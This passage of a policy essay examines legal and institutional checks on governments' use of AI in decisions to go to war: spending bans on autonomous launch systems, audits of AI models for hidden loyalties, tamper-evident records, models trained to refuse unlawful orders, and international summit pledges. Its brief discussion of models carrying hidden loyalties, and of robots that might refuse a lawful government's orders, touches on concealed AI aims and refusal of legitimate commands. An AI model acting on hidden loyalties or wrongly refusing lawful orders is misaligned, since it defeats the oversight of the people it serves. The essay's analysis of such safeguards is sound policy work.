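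A 1981 Justice Department opinion conceded that Congress can forbid a president from delegating a duty that a law creates. A president responding to a nuclear attack would rely on the Constitution rather than on a law, and would have a stronger case for delegating.

Deeks and Waxman suggest a ban on spending money to develop an autonomous launch system. Congress could base the ban on its clear power to create and equip the armed forces. The ban would also be easier to enforce, because a president cannot switch on a system that nobody has built. If the system existed, a president might claim a right to switch it on when the nation's survival was at stake, and engineers would find it hard to build one that worked only in those cases.

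The courts may never settle the question. Deeks and Waxman expect that a president could sign the ban, say the executive would apply it only as far as the Constitution allows, and add that there were no plans for such a system.

### Rules for the AI a government buys

A legislature could also set conditions on the AI that its government uses to prepare decisions on war.

| Safeguard | Who gains a say | Main cost | Status in the United States |
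|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Rival companies, which can check each other's models | Duplicated work | Pentagon practice, but no general legal duty |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Auditors | Access to trade secrets and classified systems | Idea |
| Records open to legislators | A committee cleared to see secrets | Less candid advice, risk of leaks | Proposed for weapons, not for advice on going to war |
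| AI tools for the legislature | Legislators and their staff | Secure computers and access to data | Idea for decisions on war |

Using several suppliers keeps any one company from controlling the government's AI. But a legislature should not count on those suppliers to restrain the executive, because the executive can replace a company that refuses.

Auditors looking for hidden loyalties in an AI model need to see its training data as well as the finished model. In Erskine's collection of recommendations, Deeks advises defence ministries to require access to data, training methods and known limits in their contracts. It also matters who employs the auditors. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within. Auditors would be better protected at the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress,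 because the president cannot dismiss its head.

Opening records to legislators threatens secrecy most. A government could reduce that risk by giving the legislature a digital fingerprint of each new record, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if the file is altered. The code would reveal nothing secret to legislators, but a later inquiry could use it to check whether a record had been changed since officials created it. Officials could still avoid the rule by using a system that keeps no records or by asking a colleague in person.

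Records also have limits as evidence. Erskine and Davis point out in the same collection that the steps that produced a model's output may be impossible to audit, even though the output itself is easy to document. Ruhl proposes a simpler kind of disclosure that needs no AI, requiring presidents to attach their lawyers' opinions to each report on the use of force.

Legislators could use AI to compare a government's claims with earlier intelligence, or to find a dissenting footnote in a long intelligence estimate, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraq. But a tool that summarises only what the executive hands over would repeat the executive's omissions, so access to the underlying intelligence matters more than the software. The legislature would also need its own contract and computers, or the executive could see legislators' questions and cut off the service.

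### Models that refuse unlawful orders

A model trained to refuse unlawful orders could replace some of the resistance lost when AI takes over from human officers. The main objection is that this gives control to whoever writes the model's rules. If a company trains an army's robots never to act against a parliament, its engineers decide what counts as a parliament, which emergency powers are valid and who settles disputes. Voters did not choose those engineers, and the robots might refuse a lawful government's orders during a real attack.

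If the executive wrote the rules instead, the robots might treat every presidential order as lawful. It would be better for the legislature to pass a short public list of forbidden acts, such as closing the legislature by force or detaining its members. Courts would settle disputes about the list, and independent testers would check that the robots followed it. The company would then carry out a rule that elected people had approved. If an order was doubtful, the model could pause and refer it to a named person outside the chain of command, though this would slow the response.

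Even good rules would not give robots the variety of opinion found in a human army. If 20 officers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent. If 20 robots run the same model, which has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance is 10 per cent, because they all refuse or all obey. Dividing the robots among four independent models, each with the same chance of refusing, would raise it to 34 per cent. This increase is a better reason to want several suppliers than the hope that a company will object.

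No US law requires a model to refuse unlawful orders. The September ruling in the Anthropic case makes it riskier for a supplier to train a model to do so on the supplier's own initiative, because the court treated training a model to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation.

### The Australian National University project

The fullest set of proposals specifically about AI and the resort to force comes from a project that Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's defence department. Its researchers discussed their ideas with Australian officials in July 2024 and later submitted a version to the United Nations, but no government has to follow the proposals.

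Jenny Davis recommends prohibiting the automation of decisions to use force. She also wants senior officers and intelligence specialists, rather than technicians, to work with AI advice. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest having an independent regulator, modelled on those for other dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, check risk assessments. Yee-Kuang Heng would give some analysts the standing task of challenging what AI systems produce. Neil Renic proposes using virtual-reality exercises to find the point at which faster decisions leave people unable to reason or intervene.

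Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of lawyers, ethicists, engineers, decision makers and members of civil society. It would sit within the military's structure, with strong links to politics and the law, and would advise on decisions to use force. It would have no veto, and a leader in a hurry could bypass it, as Blair did with his cabinet committee. A legislature could strengthen the body by requiring its written opinion before any vote on a war.

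Most of the recommendations would improve the advice a leader receives without changing how many people must agree. They also take time, and Osonde Osoba, one of the project's researchers, warns that a slow review could weaken deterrence if an enemy thought it would delay a response. This is a serious objection to reviewing each decision during an attack, but a much weaker one to checking the software beforehand or delaying a war that a government chooses to start.

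### Why international rules mostly leave out the resort to force

Governments have held three large summits on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summit declarations are pledges that no one can enforce. At A Coruña only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China did not. UN General Assembly resolutions win more votes, but they do not bind states either. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted one on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although several nuclear powers opposed it.

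The US-led declaration of 2023 came close to covering the decision to fight. Its February draft, quoted by Deeks and Waxman, called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that governments endorsed in November left that sentence out.

The history of the talks partly explains the gap. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under a treaty on particularly harmful conventional weapons, which belongs to the law on how states fight. Later meetings adopted much of the same agenda. The UN Charter already covers when states may use force, so governments can say that no new rule is needed. States also cannot inspect the advice a rival's cabinet received the way they can examine a captured weapon.

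Erskine proposes adding "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" to the existing norms. These responsibilities would set out whether, when and how leaders may use AI in judging whether to go to war. Nobody could check whether governments followed such a norm, so they could adopt it fairly easily, but it would do little to restrain them.

Rules about behaviour that both sides can see are more likely to work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop dangerous manoeuvres between their warships, and each navy could see whether the other complied. Two states could similarly agree to keep their uncrewed vessels a set distance apart and not to answer sonar jamming with gunfire. This would make an accidental war less likely, though it would not give anyone a new say in a deliberate one. Deeks recommends that close allies test their AI systems against each other, which they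 could do without waiting for their rivals.

### When the leader controls enforcement

Many of these rules depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The president's lawyers decide what counts as hostilities, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who overspend, and under ARI's proposal commanders could waive the five-second rule. In December 2025 Congress restricted Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he released the unedited video of a strike on a boat. According to Ruhl, Hegseth reportedly did not intend to comply, since the penalty put him at little risk.

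A rule is harder to evade if the leader needs something that another body holds, such as new money or a second launch code. Congress needs no one's permission to refuse money, but it cannot make a finance officer stop spending or a launch officer wait for the code. If those officers obey the president, Congress has to rely on the courts, which have usually declined to rule on war powers, or on impeachment, where removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate.
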